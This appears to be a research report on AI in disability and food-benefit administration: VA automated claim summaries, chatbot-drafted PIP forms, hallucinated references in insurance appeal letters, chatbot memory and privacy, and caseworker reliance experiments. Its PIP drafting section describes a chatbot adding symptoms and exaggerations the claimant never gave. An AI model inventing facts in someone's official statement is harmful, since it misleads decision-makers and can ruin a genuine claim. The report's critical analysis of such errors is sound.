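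In the remaining approach, the model summarised the excerpt, turned its summary into pseudocode (a plain outline of a program's steps) and then turned the pseudocode into a program. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register but left out the exemptions for those who are physically or mentally unfit for work or who care for a child under six. A disabled 55-year-old who relied on it would wrongly conclude that she had to register.

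The next stage, the pseudocode, lost more details. It exempted every carer, even those who weren't caring for a young child or an incapacitated person. The final program didn't run because one rule depended on whether the applicant was head of a household, and the program never collected that fact. This was one task with one old model, but a claimant could lose details in the same way if she asks a chatbot to summarise her records and later asks it to draft an appeal from the summary. Anything missing from the summary will probably be missing from the appeal.

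### Automated summaries of US veterans' claims

In November 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported an investigation of automated claims review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability compensation to former members of the armed forces. VA employees said a tool meant to speed up the review makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to their denial.

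This description fits Automated Decision Support (ADS), which sorts through the evidence in a veteran's file and federal records and compiles a summary sheet for the person who decides the claim. VA training slides list the sheet's contents as military service, relevant medical evidence, other medical evidence and the rating schedule, which sets out the levels of disability. By May 2026, VA had extended ADS to more than 170 diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military.

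Jason Anderson, who decided claims at VA until May 2025, told The War Horse that ADS was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find evidence it had missed or correct an error. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, said his staff check by hand that VA has considered all the evidence they submit. Some of his clients have received letters incorrectly telling them they had used the wrong forms. In July 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reported that a congresswoman said some VA employees were getting incorrect information from claims technology. These accounts give examples of errors but don't show how often they occur.

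VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined automated blood pressure claims in *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). It found errors in 27 percent of the claims it reviewed, according to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors*, an article from MOAA, an association of military officers. Some blood pressure readings lacked the time or place of measurement. A high reading from an emergency room may reflect stress, so a summary that omits the setting can mislead even if the number is right. VA replied that the review covered a very early stage of the system. VA has since made several improvements, and the inspector general accepted that progress in December 2025.

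It is unclear whether ADS uses a language model. VA first piloted it before ChatGPT existed, in 2021 according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce*. Slides from 2024 by the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that handles claims, list the technologies in its automation, including software that reads scanned text, language-processing models, medical summarisers and a rules engine. VBA does not specify a large language model among them. VA's 2025 inventory of AI systems describes ADS as using machine learning, a much broader category than language models, as Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) reports. The inventory also lists a separate tool for summarising evidence, which VA had not yet deployed. ADS was probably built mostly from older software, so its errors are weak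 evidence about how well a current chatbot would summarise a medical file.

VA's published error figures don't measure ADS either, because they don't separate claims in which staff relied on it from those in which they did not. Specialists review three to five random claims from each claims rater every month. In May 2026, the three-month accuracy rate was about 94 percent for individual medical issues, against a target of 98 percent, and 84 percent for whole claims. The rate for whole claims is lower because a claim can cover several issues, any of which may contain an error.

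Accuracy for individual issues was close to 97 percent in early 2022, then fell to 90 percent before recovering to 94. VA was expanding automation over those years, but between 2021 and 2024 it also hired more than 10,000 claims processors, who needed training. In 2025 it raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, blames the rush to clear old claims. Accuracy also recovered while VA was extending ADS to more conditions, which weakens the case that the tool caused the earlier fall.

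The number of errors can rise even as accuracy improves if staff process more claims. VA processed over 3 million disability and pension claims in the 2025 fiscal year. If 16 percent of them contained an error, that would be over 480,000 claims. To find out whether ADS causes errors, VA would have to compare similar claims that equally experienced staff decided with and without it.

VA's press secretary told The War Horse that accuracy had been below target for years and had risen under the current administration. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told lawmakers that people make the decisions and that automation "will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. But a person who decides from a summary sheet may never see evidence that the sheet leaves out.

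### When a decision letter or summary leaves out favourable evidence

VA uses a different automated system for payments to the families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. It extracts data from documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules to decide some claims from beginning to end. When it grants a claim, it also generates the decision and a letter to the family, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site.

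The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined this system. Its summary reports that at least 8,000 decisions or letters omitted findings in the family's favour and had other faults, such as incomplete accounts of the evidence or incorrect formatting. At least 2 percent of decisions had legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. The inspector general attributes the faults to the system's predefined rules and processes, so a language model probably didn't cause them. The 8,000 figure includes formatting faults, so it doesn't show how many families lost information they needed.

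If a decision letter omits findings in the claimant's favour, a summary of the letter cannot supply them. A claimant may ask a chatbot to explain every line and still not learn that the agency had accepted part of her case. She could then spend her appeal proving a point the agency does not dispute.

Veterans Affairs Canada uses an AI tool to summarise disability applications for its decision-makers, and has tried to limit the harm from omissions in the summaries. If the summary is enough to support approval, decision-makers can approve the claim without reading every document. Otherwise, they must read the whole file before making a final decision. The department compared decisions made with and without the tool and concluded that the summaries were accurate and reliable, but it gave no figures. Applicants can request a copy of the summary, and the department tells them in the decision letter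 if staff used the tool.

This arrangement should catch most omissions that would otherwise lead to a refusal. It is less likely to catch missing evidence that would have counted against the claim, because staff may approve the claim without finding it. A veteran would usually have no reason to complain about that error, so the department would need to check a sample of approvals against the full files to learn how often it happens.

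## Drafting claim forms, statements and appeal letters

A claimant signs a claim form as her own account, so a false sentence in it becomes her false statement, even if a chatbot wrote it.

People who ask a chatbot to "write my form" may be asking for any of three jobs.

- **Rewording** puts the claimant's own facts into clear sentences. She types "cant grip peeler, daughter does it", and the model writes, "I cannot grip a peeler, so my daughter peels the vegetables."
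- **Matching** connects her facts to the legal test. The model explains that PIP gives more points for physical help than for a reminder, and asks which of them her daughter provides.
- **Supplying** adds facts or arguments that she never gave, such as a symptom common among people with her condition.

A model can make mistakes when it rewords a claimant's account or matches it to the benefit criteria, but the claimant can compare the result with what she told the model. Legal arguments the model adds can cite invented court decisions, as in *Mavy* and *Gunnarsson*, though anyone can check whether a decision exists. If the model adds a fact about the claimant's daily life, such as a detail about her kitchen, only she and perhaps her family can tell whether it is true.

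Matching and supplying can involve the same content. A good adviser might ask, "Do your fingers go numb?", and the question may remind the claimant of a real symptom. Putting "My fingers go numb" in a draft without asking is a guess, and a tired claimant may leave it in.

### Pain, fatigue and a one-month deadline

When DWP asks a PIP claimant for information, *The Social Security (Personal Independence Payment) Regulations 2013* give her one month to send it, or longer if DWP thinks that reasonable. If she misses the deadline without good reason, DWP must refuse the part of the claim the information relates to. DWP takes her health into account when deciding whether her reason is good. She has to write pages about her condition in that time, which is hard if her hands hurt or she struggles to organise her thoughts.

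Research on other kinds of writing suggests that models can help. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) cites a study in which neurodivergent people used generative AI to cope with fatigue, brain fog and difficulty planning. A survey described in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) found that students with ADHD, dyslexia, dyspraxia or autism commonly used ChatGPT when they struggled to concentrate or organise their thoughts. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (2026), a researcher with chronic pain describes starting an email and letting the software finish it.

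These are mostly people's own reports about study and office work, where a slightly wrong sentence usually does little harm. They make it plausible that rewording saves a disabled claimant effort, but they don't show that the resulting forms are accurate.

### An invented PIP answer about cooking

The packer is hypothetical, and so are the notes, drafts and medical records in this example. She lives in Leeds and types these notes into a chatbot for the question about preparing food:

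> arthritis both hands, v sore and stiff. bad days cant hold knife or peeler, daughter chops veg and lifts pan. dropped pan of potatoes in aug, burnt foot. better days use fat handled knife. takes over an hour w rests, used to be half an hour. if i do lunch hands no good for tea

The table compares her notes with PIP's four conditions for being able to do an activity. The regulations define three of them, and the meaning of the fourth, "acceptable standard", comes from Turn2us' plain-English guide *Preparing food*.

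| Test | Meaning | In her notes | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safely | In a way unlikely to harm her or anyone else, during the activity or afterwards | One dropped pan and a burned foot | Whether her grip often fails |
| To an acceptable standard | Well enough, including without too much pain or exhaustion | Sore, stiff hands | How bad the pain gets while she cooks |
| Repeatedly | As often as she reasonably needs to do it | Cannot cook in the evening after cooking lunch | Whether this also happens on better days |
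| In a reasonable time | No more than twice the longest time that someone without the condition would normally take | Over an hour with rests | How much of the hour she spends working |

The legal comparison is with a slow cook who doesn't have arthritis, though her old time of half an hour is useful evidence. If that cook might take 40 minutes, the limit is 80 minutes, and "over an hour" may fall within it. Time spent waiting for potatoes to boil doesn't count, because only active involvement matters, according to a Northern Ireland decision summarised in Law Centre NI's *Daily Living Activity 1 Preparing food* (2026). Her rests could matter, since one issue in *RH v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* was whether a man could do activities repeatedly despite needing to rest before and after them.

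The kind of help also affects the score. Schedule 1 to the regulations defines assistance as physical intervention by another person, which excludes speech. Chopping and lifting the pan for the packer count as assistance, so on a bad day she meets the four-point descriptor. On a better day she needs only the thick-handled knife, an aid that scores two points.

The biggest gap in her notes is that they don't say how many days are bad. DWP looks at a year, normally the three months before the date of the claim and the nine months after it, and asks which descriptor applies on more than half of the days. If no single descriptor does, but two or more point-scoring descriptors cover more than half of the days between them, DWP uses the one that applies on the most days, or the higher-scoring one if they tie. The table applies these rules to a typical week.

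| Days needing physical help | Days needing only an aid | Days with no difficulty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A difference of one day a week can halve or double a claimant's score, and exaggerating can lower it. A claimant who needs help on two days a week and an aid on two others scores four points, but if she reports a third day with the aid, she scores two.

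A model that relies on a simplified guide can also match the facts to the wrong descriptor. Turn2us tells readers that if more than one descriptor is true, they get points only for the one that is true most often. Under the regulations, however, if two descriptors each apply on more than half of the days, the claimant gets the higher score. Someone who needs reminding every day (two points) and physical help on four days a week (four points) should therefore score four, although the guide's wording suggests two.

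A faithful draft of the packer's answer might read:

> I have arthritis in both hands, which are very sore and stiff. On bad days I cannot hold a knife or peeler, so my daughter chops the vegetables and lifts the pan. In August I dropped a pan of potatoes and burned my foot. On better days I use a thick-handled knife. Cooking takes me over an hour with rests, and it used to take half an hour. If I cook lunch, my hands are no good for cooking in the evening. [How many days in a normal week are bad days?]

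The model's draft has a blank for the number of bad days, with a request to fill it in. The packer and her daughter look back through their text messages and settle on about four a week. Citizens Advice's *Q3*, a guide to this question on the form, says claimants may estimate their bad days if they make clear that they are estimating. The packer adds, "I estimate that four days in a normal week are bad days."

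A model that supplies facts might write this instead:

> Because of severe arthritis, I cannot prepare food on most days. My fingers go numb, and I often drop pans and knives and get burned. I need my daughter's help with every meal.

Many people would probably find this draft more persuasive. The model guessed "most days" correctly, but the packer never mentioned numbness or dropping knives, and the draft presents one accident as a regular occurrence. It also leaves out her better days, how long cooking takes and the trouble with a second meal, all of which matter to the legal test. Her daughter doesn't help with every meal, and the packer would have to admit that if an assessor asked.

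### How an added symptom can damage a true claim

Suppose the packer's GP wrote in September, "Grip weak. No numbness, sensation normal." The hospital recorded one burn, and an occupational therapist noted that she cooks with an adapted knife on better days. The faithful draft agrees with all three records, but the supplied draft conflicts with each.

A decision-maker who notices that the numbness is untrue may doubt the rest of the claim, including the daughter's help, which earns four points and may rest on little more than the packer's word. In Mrs YC's case, a tribunal mistakenly believed that she had exaggerated the distance to a shop, and this affected its whole view of her honesty. The packer really would have exaggerated, so she would have less to argue on appeal.

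A fact missing from the records is a different matter, since GPs seldom note details such as who chops a patient's vegetables. In the Upper Tribunal's *IC v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2025), the judge held that tribunals should not automatically give medical evidence less weight because it doesn't address the PIP descriptors, since it usually wasn't written for the hearing. A claimant therefore doesn't need to stretch her account to fit her records, or invent details to make up for thin ones.

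Facts that a chatbot adds can also fail the legal test. It might add a perching stool because that is a standard example of a kitchen aid. According to Law Centre NI's summary of a 2018 decision, a claimant is unlikely to need one unless she can't stand safely for more than a few minutes. The packer has bad hands but no trouble standing, and so is unlikely to need a stool.

### Appeal letters for denied radiology procedures

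No published study appears to have measured how accurately language models draft disability benefit forms or appeals. The nearest evidence comes from letters to US health insurers. In *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026) had models write appeals against an insurer's refusal in a simulated case. They tested Claude 3.5, Nova Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and ChatGPT-4o, all several generations old, using instructions alone, sample letters or other examples, and retrieved documents.

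Four radiologists rated each of the 12 letters without knowing which model or method had produced it, for a total of 48 assessments. Radiology Business' *Large language models offer potential for helping appeal denied radiology claims* mistakenly describes these as 48 letters.

The letters averaged 3.9 out of 5 for content and 4.3 for grammar and structure, with no significant difference between models or prompting methods. The radiologists thought the letter would be a useful template in 73 percent of cases, and expected to spend less than ten minutes editing it in 71 percent. But they disagreed with each other a great deal, so the averages are a poor guide to the quality of any one letter. Their agreement on content scored -0.18, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

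The radiologists flagged hallucinations in 16 of the 48 assessments. The rate was 58 percent for ChatGPT-4o and 25 percent across the three offline models. If each model wrote three letters, those rates correspond to 7 of 12 assessments and 9 of 36. In that case, at least five of the 12 letters, and possibly all of them, contained something a radiologist flagged.

The letters cited 44 references. Of the offline models' references, 80 percent were fabricated, compared with 29 percent of ChatGPT-4o's. But ChatGPT-4o also received the most hallucination flags, which suggests that checking the references alone would have missed other errors.

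Newer models may be better at citing research. In a 2024 study, *Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services*, every model was poor at citing real and relevant research. For *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write letters asking insurers to approve kidney medicines in 29 scenarios. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, the letters did well on clinical reasoning and citations but were weaker on diagnostic codes and safety details.

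These results only partly apply to public benefits. An insurance appeal usually argues that a treatment is medically necessary, so a doctor can support it with published research and correct the draft from clinical knowledge. A PIP appeal argues that the claimant meets a legal test of daily living, and an SSDI appeal argues that the claimant cannot work. Journal articles seldom settle either question, so invented references are probably less dangerous in a benefits statement than invented facts about the claimant's life. A radiologist marking a simulated case has no reason to look for invented facts of that kind. None of the letters in these studies went to a real insurer, so the studies don't show whether the appeals would have succeeded.

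Doctors also write evidence for benefit claims, but there is little research on whether they use language models to do it. German trainee GPs interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that language models relieved them of some work on certificates, reports and summaries. A model could also add a limitation to a doctor's letter that the doctor never observed. The claimant may not know to object, and the decision-maker may trust the letter more than the claimant's own account.

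### What claimants and advisers report

On the members' forum of Benefits and Work, a British website that publishes guides to claiming, claimants have described using AI for their applications. In the thread *Anyone used AI, Artificial Intelligence for applications?*, begun around autumn 2023, a member called Yumi found some early answers "worse than useless", but they improved after a lot of trial and error and with plenty of detail from the site's guides. Yumi valued having a starting point when "burned out" and facing deadlines.

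Yumi says AI can rewrite bullet points and organise jumbled thoughts, both of which reword what the claimant provides. Yumi also says "AI can generate symptoms of conditions", which adds new information. Some of this information did fit the claimant, who hadn't thought to mention it, according to Yumi, who also asks whether AI encourages people to lie or exaggerate. A moderator replies that it could tempt claimants to include problems that affect other people with their condition. The moderator also warns that AI can give a false impression of what a claimant is able to do, which DWP could hold against them.

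In late 2025, a member with ADHD said on the same thread that ChatGPT had organised a complaint about an assessment and softened its tone. The member wrote the points first and asked for relevant laws and guidelines, but still found occasional mistakes. The complaint said the assessor had taken articulate speech as a sign of general ability. A decision-maker could draw the same conclusion from a polished statement, so a claimant who finds planning or writing difficult may want to mention that she had help with it.

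In *ChatGPT*, a 2026 thread on the forum, a member called Jaged wrote that they used to put everything into every answer out of anxiety. ChatGPT helped them understand each question, and typing was much easier than weeks of handwriting with fatigue. After each answer, it also explained why Jaged's problems matched what an assessor would expect from someone of that age with that illness. That reassurance is worth little, because an answer can be typical of an illness but untrue of the claimant. Another member used Google's Gemini to produce a 19-page statement for a PIP review and urged others to check every output against their own experience.

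A moderator spoke to a client who had used the free version of ChatGPT for a PIP mandatory reconsideration and won. Nobody can tell whether the client would have won without the letter. Claimants who lost may be less likely to post, and neither Jaged nor the Gemini user had a decision to report. These accounts show what people use chatbots for and what they find helpful, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

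### What agencies and tribunals have said

DWP does not appear to have published a rule on PIP answers written with AI. The Benefits and Work moderator who answered Jaged thought it didn't matter whether assessors disliked ChatGPT, because they have to decide whether the claimant meets the criteria, and people have always had help from advisers and relatives. That seems right, but a moderator's opinion doesn't bind DWP.

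In April 2026 a minister said that DWP was not using generative AI to assist people directly in making claims, though it was exploring how AI could help, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Another minister said in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) that over 90 percent of people making new PIP applications can submit their health information online after starting the claim by phone. This means more claimants can now paste in text written elsewhere.

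The Personal Independence Payment form may change. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026), published on 24 November, lists a better form, clearer guidance and better assessment of fluctuating conditions among the review's recommendations. The government plans a White Paper in the new year. A chatbot trained on the current form could still fit answers to the old questions after a new one is introduced.

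Tribunals have begun to issue guidance on AI. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada, which hears benefits appeals, has a practice direction for people who use AI in their appeals, *Using artificial intelligence in appeals at the Social Security Tribunal*. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) is for judges and their staff, so claimants can't treat it as instructions for their own statements.

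### Privacy of uploaded medical records

A chatbot can reword the packer's notes about cooking without her name, National Insurance number or GP file. Matching her account to the medical evidence does require some records, and uploading the whole file is easier than picking out three relevant pages. But the file may also include a miscarriage, past depression or a relative's illness, all unrelated to her hands.

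For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell chatbots. Participants usually described a need without naming their diagnosis, for example by asking for wheelchair-accessible places. They mentioned diagnoses mainly when asking medical questions. Leaving out the diagnosis is hard when drafting a benefits claim, because claimants have to name their condition on the form.

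Participants also saw the chatbot as a listener who wouldn't judge what they disclosed, but thought the company behind it was keeping their data. Taheri and colleagues cite a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60 percent of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 percent of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

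Many chatbots now carry details from one conversation into later ones. An analysis of 80 ChatGPT users, also cited by Taheri and colleagues, found that the system had created 96 percent of the stored memories without being asked, and that 35 percent of users had memories containing health information. In benefits work, this puts accuracy at risk as well as privacy. If the packer's daughter uses the same account to help a neighbour claim PIP, the chatbot could include the packer's weak grip in the neighbour's form. One of the researchers had a milder problem of this kind when an assistant put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

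The terms that apply to an uploaded record depend on the AI provider and often on the type of account, and companies change them. A claimant needs to know how long the company keeps files, whether it trains models on them and whether its staff can read them. In the United States, the medical privacy law HIPAA binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, but generally doesn't cover what a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot. An adviser who uploads a client's health records needs the client's agreement and a tool that the adviser's organisation has approved.

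Some of a claimant's records may reach a chatbot without her knowledge. A doctor quoted in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, a study of AI tools that doctors use without their employer's approval, described entering information from radiology reports into GPT to write letters that patients could understand. A claimant can control what she uploads herself, but deleting a conversation may not delete what the chatbot stored in its memory, so she should check both her saved conversations and the memory after sending the form.

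## How far people follow the answers they are given

A chatbot's answer can help or harm only if somebody relies on it. Overreliance means following wrong advice and underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and the same adviser can do both with the same chatbot.

A chatbot's benchmark score doesn't show how accurate its users will be, because that also depends on which of its answers they follow. Suppose an adviser can answer half of her clients' SNAP questions correctly from memory, and a chatbot gets 90 percent right. If she always follows the chatbot, she will be right 90 percent of the time, and if she always ignores it, 50 percent. If she follows seven answers in ten but can't tell which are correct, she will be right 78 percent of the time (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50). If she could spot every wrong answer and use her own knowledge instead, she would be right 95 percent of the time.

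### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how far caseworkers follow the answers they are given. Between May and July 2025, they had 125 caseworkers at California nonprofits each answer 45 multiple-choice questions about the state's version of SNAP, and asked them not to look anything up. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and many such caseworkers have to know a dozen or more programmes.

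The questions were meant to be difficult. The researchers started from national records of the mistakes state agencies make in SNAP cases, such as ignoring income or misapplying a deduction. GPT-4 generated questions about these mistakes, and auditors who check SNAP cases selected and edited the realistic ones. At least two auditors confirmed each answer. The experiment used 89 of the finished benchmark's 770 questions. In *SNAP scenarios*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues offer 500 of the 770 to agencies and researchers on request. They keep the other 270 separate for anyone concerned that a model was trained on the first 500.

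In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income. She can if she is over 60 and receives Social Security benefits, but not if she is younger and has no legally recognised disability. Caseworkers saw a card with the client's age, disability status and other details beside each question.

The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers fixed in advance how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, using ten levels that ranged from 21 wrong (53 percent accuracy) to none. The suggestions came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, but the results depend less on any particular model because the researchers controlled the accuracy.

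| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' scores by 27 points. The worst chatbots still raised them by 8 points, because they were slightly more accurate than caseworkers working alone.

A caseworker who copied every suggestion from a perfect chatbot would have scored 100 percent. But caseworkers' scores began to lag behind the chatbot's accuracy once it reached about 80 percent, and the gap was large above 90 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It was clearest on hard questions, where caseworkers averaged only 65 percent even when every suggestion was right.

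The gap between chatbot accuracy and caseworkers' scores is well established, but it is less certain that the scores level off. A straight line fits the results slightly better than the three group averages do. On that line, each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds about 0.57 of a point to the caseworker's score, so the gap keeps widening but the scores keep rising. The middle group had only 17 people, too few to show exactly where any levelling off begins.

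Carelessness doesn't explain much of the gap either. About 37 percent of participants failed a difficult attention check, but those who passed still averaged only 76.6 percent with the best chatbots.

### Right and wrong suggestions were almost equally persuasive

For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a correct suggestion and others saw an incorrect one. Caseworkers without help answered 38 percent of these questions correctly. That rose to 73 percent with a correct suggestion and fell to about 19 percent with an incorrect one.

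Assuming that suggestions never pushed caseworkers away from the suggested answer, these figures imply that correct suggestions fixed about 56 percent of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong (a gain of 35 points out of a possible 62), and incorrect ones spoiled about 51 percent of the answers that would otherwise have been right. Caseworkers were therefore only slightly more likely to change their minds when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

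They also couldn't tell afterwards how accurate their chatbot had been. When the researchers asked them what share of the suggestions were correct, their estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with the true figures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, they estimated 76 percent, while the true figure was about 86 percent.

How often caseworkers followed the chatbot seems to have depended mostly on personal habit. Those with poor chatbots agreed with the suggestions about as often as those with good ones, and caseworkers who had agreed more often earlier were more likely to agree again. Years of experience made little difference to scores. Caseworkers who thought highly of their chatbot scored better, probably because every chatbot in the experiment was more accurate than the average caseworker alone. The same confidence in a chatbot less accurate than they were would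 have lowered their scores.

Questions that depended on the client's circumstances, like the one about travel costs, were especially difficult. Unaided caseworkers answered 33 percent of them correctly, compared with only 7 percent for those who saw a wrong suggestion. There were only four such questions, but real benefits questions often depend on circumstances too. Changing the client's age or gender on the card had no significant effect on accuracy when it didn't affect the correct answer.

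The suggestions didn't save time. Caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. Slightly fewer caseworkers reported high or very high mental effort when they had suggestions (56 percent, against 61 percent without), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment left out the time it takes to write a question for a chatbot and ask follow-ups.

### The accuracy at which a chatbot starts to help

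Whether a chatbot helps depends on how well its user would do without it. Let c be a caseworker's accuracy with no suggestion, r her accuracy after a right suggestion, and w her accuracy after a wrong one. If the chatbot is right a share p of the time, her average accuracy with it is:

p × r + (1 − p) × w

The chatbot makes no difference on average when this equals c. Solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

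p = (c − w) ÷ (r − w)

She does better with the chatbot than alone only when its accuracy is above the break-even level. For someone who follows every suggestion, r is 100 percent and w is zero, so the break-even accuracy equals her unaided accuracy. The table applies the formula to the 35 questions.

| Questions | No suggestion (c) | Right suggestion (r) | Wrong suggestion (w) | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
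|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

A chatbot that was right only one time in five would still have helped caseworkers on hard questions, because they rarely knew the correct answer themselves. On easy questions, it had to be right more than four times in five to help, because a correct suggestion raised accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 45.

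The overall figure of 36 percent depends on the mix of questions, and 20 of the 35 were hard. On the full 45-question test, which was easier on average, the straight line gives a break-even point of about 48 percent, just below the score of the worst chatbot tested.

The break-even accuracy of 81 percent is a rough estimate because it comes from only four easy questions. Within the usual margin of error, the benefit of a right suggestion on those questions could be anywhere from nothing to about 23 points, so the break-even accuracy could be as low as two-thirds or so high that no chatbot would help. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well unaided caseworkers answered them, using an average of about 16 answers per question. Some questions will have looked easy or hard by luck, which probably makes the break-even figure a little too high for easy questions and too low for hard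 ones.

The formula assumes that r and w stay the same as the chatbot's accuracy changes. The experiment supports this, because the chatbot's overall accuracy had almost no effect on caseworkers' answers once the researchers accounted for whether a suggestion was right or wrong. But the test was short, and nobody told the caseworkers which answers were wrong. When planning the study, the researchers had simulated caseworkers who stopped trusting the chatbot after repeated errors. The real caseworkers showed no clear sign of this, though one who learned that a client had lost her food benefit because of a chatbot might well become more sceptical.

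The value of c also depends on what the person would do instead. Caseworkers in the experiment had to answer from memory, but 45 percent said they normally used Google more than once a day. If looking up the rules raised their accuracy on hard questions to 50 percent, and r and w stayed the same, the break-even accuracy would rise from 17 to about 68 percent. The formula also counts every error equally, although a mistake about whether someone can apply may matter far more than one about a small deduction.

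### Nava's chatbot in tests and in daily use

Nava, a US company that works on government benefit services, built a chatbot for caseworkers that searches approved policy documents and cites them. It correctly answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions in the experiment, but only 76 percent when the researchers removed the answer options. Many of the answers they marked wrong discussed minor points and left out the main one. The lower score probably better reflects ordinary use, because clients' questions don't come with four possible answers.

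The difference matters most for easy questions. If the chatbot were equally accurate at every level of difficulty, the formula predicts that caseworkers would get 77 percent of easy questions right with a chatbot that is 85 percent accurate, and 72 percent with one that is 76 percent accurate. They got 75 percent right alone, so the less accurate chatbot would make them do worse. The chatbot is probably more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones, which would reduce this risk.

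Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, summarise the experiment as showing that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40 percent. This is a relative increase, not a gain of 40 percentage points. Nava PBC (2026) puts it at 42 percent, which roughly matches the average rise from 49 to 70 percent across all the simulated chatbots. By the experiment's straight-line estimate, a chatbot that is 85 percent accurate would add about 21 percentage points to caseworkers' accuracy, and one that is 76 percent accurate would add about 16.

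Those predictions apply only when caseworkers see the chatbot's answer, and in practice they often didn't ask for one. Chen and colleagues also report a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use fell over time, though some sites had a few very keen users. The pilot was inconclusive on whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome, partly because the sample was small and fewer people answered the final survey.

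Some caseworkers ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot that the chatbot existed, according to Nava PBC. Others felt they already knew the answer, preferred official websites or worried that the rules might be out of date. A client loses the benefit of a right answer when the caseworker never asks, just as when the caseworker rejects good advice. Some of this caution was sensible, because an experienced caseworker with an easy question gains little from a chatbot, and checking an official website is a good habit. Caseworkers wanted a visible "last updated" date on every answer, which would help them judge when to rely on it.

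The experiment probably makes the chatbot look more useful than it would be in daily use. Experts chose the most helpful correct suggestion for each question, and caseworkers didn't have to think of a good prompt. But the experts also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions, so errors may be easier to spot in daily use. Caseworkers couldn't ask the chatbot to explain its suggestions, and the suggestions didn't quote the policy documents. The researchers are now testing such quotations as a possible remedy. All the questions concerned one programme in one state, and some of the rules have since changed.

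The researchers measured answers to hypothetical questions, so the results don't show whether more clients would have received the right benefits. They also don't show how claimants would do if they used a chatbot without a caseworker. Claimants may know less than caseworkers, which would lower c and make a fairly weak chatbot look useful. They may also be less able to recognise a wrong answer, which would lower w and raise the break-even point. Nobody appears to have measured these figures for claimants.

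### Trust among SNAP applicants

The closest evidence about claimants is *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, a study of ten SNAP applicants who had each been refused at least once. In hour-long interviews, they described their experiences, read a sample refusal letter and questioned the study's Indiana SNAP assistant, which ran on GPT-4o. The researchers wanted to know how trust in the assistant affected "administrative burden", meaning the effort of learning the rules, the time and paperwork of complying with them, and the stress and stigma of applying.

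Participants rated the assistant 4.1 out of 5 for competence, 4.0 for good intentions and 3.9 for integrity. They also expected it to reduce all three burdens, with average ratings between 3.5 and 3.9. These are impressions after a brief trial. Like the British survey figures on trust in chatbots, they don't show whether the trust was justified.

Five of the ten participants accepted the assistant's answers without further checking, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. The researchers describe this as a sign of overtrust. Accepting answers unchecked does risk overreliance, but the study didn't assess whether the answers were correct, and following a correct answer without checking it does no harm. A study of ten people also can't show how common this behavior is among applicants.

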